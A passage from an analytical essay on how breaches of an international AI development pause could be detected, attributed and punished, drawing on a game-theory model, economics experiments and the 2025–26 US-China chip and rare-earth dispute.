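More than 100 countries adopted the rules, although only about a dozen had written them. The others gained by adopting them because banks that met the standard found it easier to borrow and open branches abroad. Access to chips could give AI developers a similar reason to comply.

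Other companies made money by helping banks avoid the rules. By the end of 2007 the American insurer AIG had sold protection on $379 billion of assets to banks, mostly European, that wanted to reduce the capital they had to hold. AIG was not a bank and did not have to meet the Basel standard. The government rescued it in September 2008. Similarly, the data centres in Malaysia and Singapore that rented American chips to Chinese companies did not break the export rules, but they earned money from companies the rules were meant to restrain.

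## Can a defector be identified and answered without ending cooperation for all?

When a company breaks a limit that its government promised to enforce, the other players have to detect the breach, find out who was responsible, and respond in a way that hurts that player more than the ones who kept their word. These are separate tasks, and each takes time.

### How long a state has to catch a secret advance

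Gan's model of racing companies left out any response to a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes one, but its players are two governments, a leader and a follower six months behind, and it does not model companies within them. Both governments agree to pause, and either might advance in secret.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, and each country expects half of that if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that advances secretly as the other keeps pausing gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

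| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that discovers its rival's advance in time restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would give the country only 0.6.

"In time" means before the follower overtakes the halted leader. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If research speed is constant, the catch-up time is

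ln(1 + u) / d,

where d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan takes a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project. With a six-month lag, this implies that u is about 3.9 and d about 13%.

The time shrinks during the pause, even though the gap in capability stays the same, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the follower could do research twice as fast after a year. That halves u, and the formula gives 8.2 months instead of 12. Gan's full model, in which better AI models also speed up research, gives 8.6 months.

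Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive within this shrinking window. A cheat gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, against 2.5 for keeping the agreement. The chance of timely discovery must therefore be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. With 12 months to find a secret programme, inspectors need a detection rate of 0.032 a month, or one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing rather than racing.

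| Month of the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for them. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome throughout, so the model shows when a pause is possible, but not that one will happen.

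A chance of discovery just high enough to deter cheating is too low to reliably prevent it, since a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 5% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from cooperating.

### What moves the date

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more.

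Cooperation ends sooner if the follower has more computing power. Gan's follower does research at 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power, and the five largest American owners have over 70%. Under Gan's square-root assumption, those shares would put Chinese research at about 27% of the American speed. With a follower that fast, still six months behind, cooperation lasts until month 8. This comparison is rough because it ignores rented and smuggled chips and the division of each country's chips among many companies.

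Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, which rules out the false alarms that become more common with more players. The game has only one round of decisions, so it leaves out the benefits of a long relationship. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's own calculations a leader that restarted on schedule would still reach the most advanced stage first.

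The threat to restart is less believable than the payoff table suggests. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause and 80% for a race. Given those risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

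Adding companies makes monitoring harder. In Gan's example, no agreement can start if the cost factor exceeds 47. A government that had to monitor two rival companies separately, at 27 each, would face a total of 54. Inspectors who count chips nationally would spread much of this cost, which is a good reason to monitor data centres rather than developers.

### Ordered, tolerated or unknown

When a forbidden training run is discovered, the right response depends on the government's part in it. The state may have ordered the run, known about it and let it continue, or known nothing. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. Most of this evidence would show where the chips are but not who authorised their use, so telling the three cases apart would require other evidence.

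| The government's part | Evidence that would point to it | Whom a response should target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the run | State money or chips, military staff, a guarded site | The government |
| Tolerated it | Private money, but officials approved the power supply, ignored warnings or cancelled inspections | The government, until it stops the run, and the company |
| Did not know | Forged customs or electricity records, bribed local officials | The company, with the government's help |

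None of this evidence is conclusive. A state can hide its involvement by hiring a private company, and Chinese companies often have state investors, so state money alone proves little. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the city's state security bureau.

A government's response to learning of a breach is often more informative. International law already gives weight to this response. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as an act of the Iranian state, though it found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. After the attack, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, and the Court held that their endorsement made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

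Suppose inspectors find a forbidden run in China. Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing ordered the run, a 30% chance that it tolerated it and a 50% chance that it did not know. Washington asks Beijing to close the site and admit inspectors within a month. It thinks the chance that Beijing will agree is 10% if Beijing ordered the run, 40% if it tolerated it and 90% if it did not know. If Beijing agrees, the chance that it did not know rises to 76%. If Beijing refuses, that chance falls to 12%, and the chances that it ordered the run or tolerated it are 44% each.

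In this example the request cannot show whether the government ordered the run or only tolerated it. That matters less than it seems, because the government could have stopped the run in either case, and retaliation gives it a reason to do so. A determined cheat could still give up one site and keep another.

Asking first also takes time. In Gan's model, a one-month delay before the other country can restart brings the last month of cooperation forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it to month 10.9. Each month spent establishing who was responsible therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. A treaty could reduce this loss by letting the injured side prepare its restart while it waits for an answer.

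### What an incident channel can show

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could carry the kind of request described above. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would be at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

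If a government reports a breach by one of its companies before the other side notices, that is fairly good evidence of good faith, because a government that had ordered the breach would usually have kept quiet. A denial sent after the breach is discovered proves almost nothing, since an innocent government and a guilty one would both send it. To make the denial convincing, the government would have to offer something hard to fake, such as server logs, access to the company's engineers or an invitation to inspectors.

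The government cannot use the channel to report a run it has not discovered, and the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Governments also need a reason to report their own companies. If a government hides a rogue run at home and the rival finds out, the rival treats the government as a cheat, and the country loses the 1.5 it gains from cooperation in Gan's example. With a 32% chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding the run is 0.48, about a third of what cooperation is worth. The government will report the run only if it expects to lose less than that from the rival's response to an honest report. If the rival punishes reported and concealed breaches equally, the government will not report.

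### Punishing one player or all of them

In the public-goods game with six companies, each of the other five loses 0.25 a round by racing in response to a lone defector. Suppose they can fine the defector instead, and each unit they spend takes three units from it, a common ratio in experiments. They can then remove the defector's gain of 0.75 by spending only 0.05 each, and all six can keep cooperating.

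Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested fines of this kind in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units a round and could invest them in a project that paid every group member 0.4 units for each unit invested. In half the rounds, students could then pay to reduce the earnings of chosen members, with each unit spent removing three. Groups changed every round, so nobody could profit later from having punished someone. Still, 84% punished at least once, and about three-quarters of the punishments came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Investment rose from round to round when students could punish and fell when they could not.

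People also seem to prefer a targeted response when they can choose one. In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (2009), Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari had groups of four play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs, with a 95% chance of another round after each one. Players cooperated more when they could see who had done what, or could pay to punish their current partner, than when they could only respond to a defection by defecting against everyone. They disliked indiscriminate punishment and used it less than theory would allow.

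In most of these experiments, players saw exactly what the others had done. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner added error in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012). Groups of three played 50 rounds, and each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a refusal to contribute. Even if all three contributed, at least one would appear to have refused in 27% of rounds. When players saw contributions accurately, stronger punishment led to higher earnings. With error, groups that could punish at the usual ratio, where spending one unit takes three from the target, earned less than groups that could not punish at all, even in the long run. At a ratio of one to six, earnings were about the same as without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only covered the losses from punishing.

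Players punish too readily when the evidence is poor. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), by Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni, found that people kept punishing when the information about others' contributions was inaccurate or even worthless. This is a reason to set the standard of proof in an agreement before anyone has an accusation to make.

The target may also retaliate. In Nikos Nikiforakis's *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), players could retaliate against those who had punished them, and did so after about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. Students playing for small sums are a weak guide to how governments behave, but governments can retaliate too.

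Governments also differ in how precisely they can punish a foreign developer. Washington can cut a Chinese developer off from American chips and cloud services. Beijing has little leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which sells its models in China, so it would have to punish other American companies or the whole American economy. A targeted response to an American developer's breach would therefore have to come mainly from Washington.

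### Chips and minerals, 2025–26

When governments cannot reach the player they want to influence, their retaliation can hurt others instead, as the recent trade conflict shows. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened its restrictions on chip technology, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), many saw the ban as retaliation. In April 2025, after Trump announced global tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets.

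Much of the harm fell on companies that had no part in the chip dispute. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan. On the other side, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter because of a new American licence requirement for a chip it had designed for China.

The conflict widened that autumn. In September Washington's new Affiliates Rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of, and in October Beijing broadened its rare-earth controls. The Dutch government meanwhile took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to stop production in Mexico.

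Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed on a truce. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its newest controls, each for a year. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying minerals.

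Each side came to doubt the other's compliance. American officials complained that Chinese magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than they expected. As with a hidden training run, it is hard to tell who is responsible for such a shortfall, since an order from Beijing, slow licensing officials or the exporters themselves could cause it. After the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

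The rule again hit companies first. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8% the day after its release, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9% because investors expected it to gain from the restrictions. NDTV Profit cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The measure was aimed at one industry but did not distinguish between developers that had broken a rule and those that had not.

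Beijing blamed the rule on part of the American government. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that officials there saw divisions within the administration behind the new curbs, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump. But Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sat beside Trump at the Shenzhen summit three days after the rule's release, led two of the agencies that helped draft it. Blaming a faction was therefore partly a choice, which let Beijing avoid retaliating against a president it wanted to keep on good terms with.

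The truce has held so far, but its deadlines are short. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027. China did the same for its newest rare-earth controls, and the pause on its gallium ban now runs to January 27. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to American military users remains. The Straits Times notes that Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new, by letting the pause expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

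Washington tested the truce again on November 25 by announcing plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Beijing responded by calling for dialogue and reserving the right to act. People familiar with the plan had told reporters that total tariffs would stay within the levels already agreed.

The episode is better evidence that rivals can contain a quarrel than that they can enforce a limit on AI. Neither government had promised the other to restrain its AI developers, so the American rule was not a response to a breach. Each side also held something the other badly needed, and this mutual dependence would weaken if either found other suppliers. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months.

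Retaliation of this kind is also hard to undo. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse* cites research on the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which made affected American companies 82% more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese supplier. They took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia, and many may keep it after a truce. Companies that have spent years and borrowed money to adapt to a punishment have little reason to go back. A developer that had built its own supply of chips during a dispute would likewise be harder to restrain in the next agreement.
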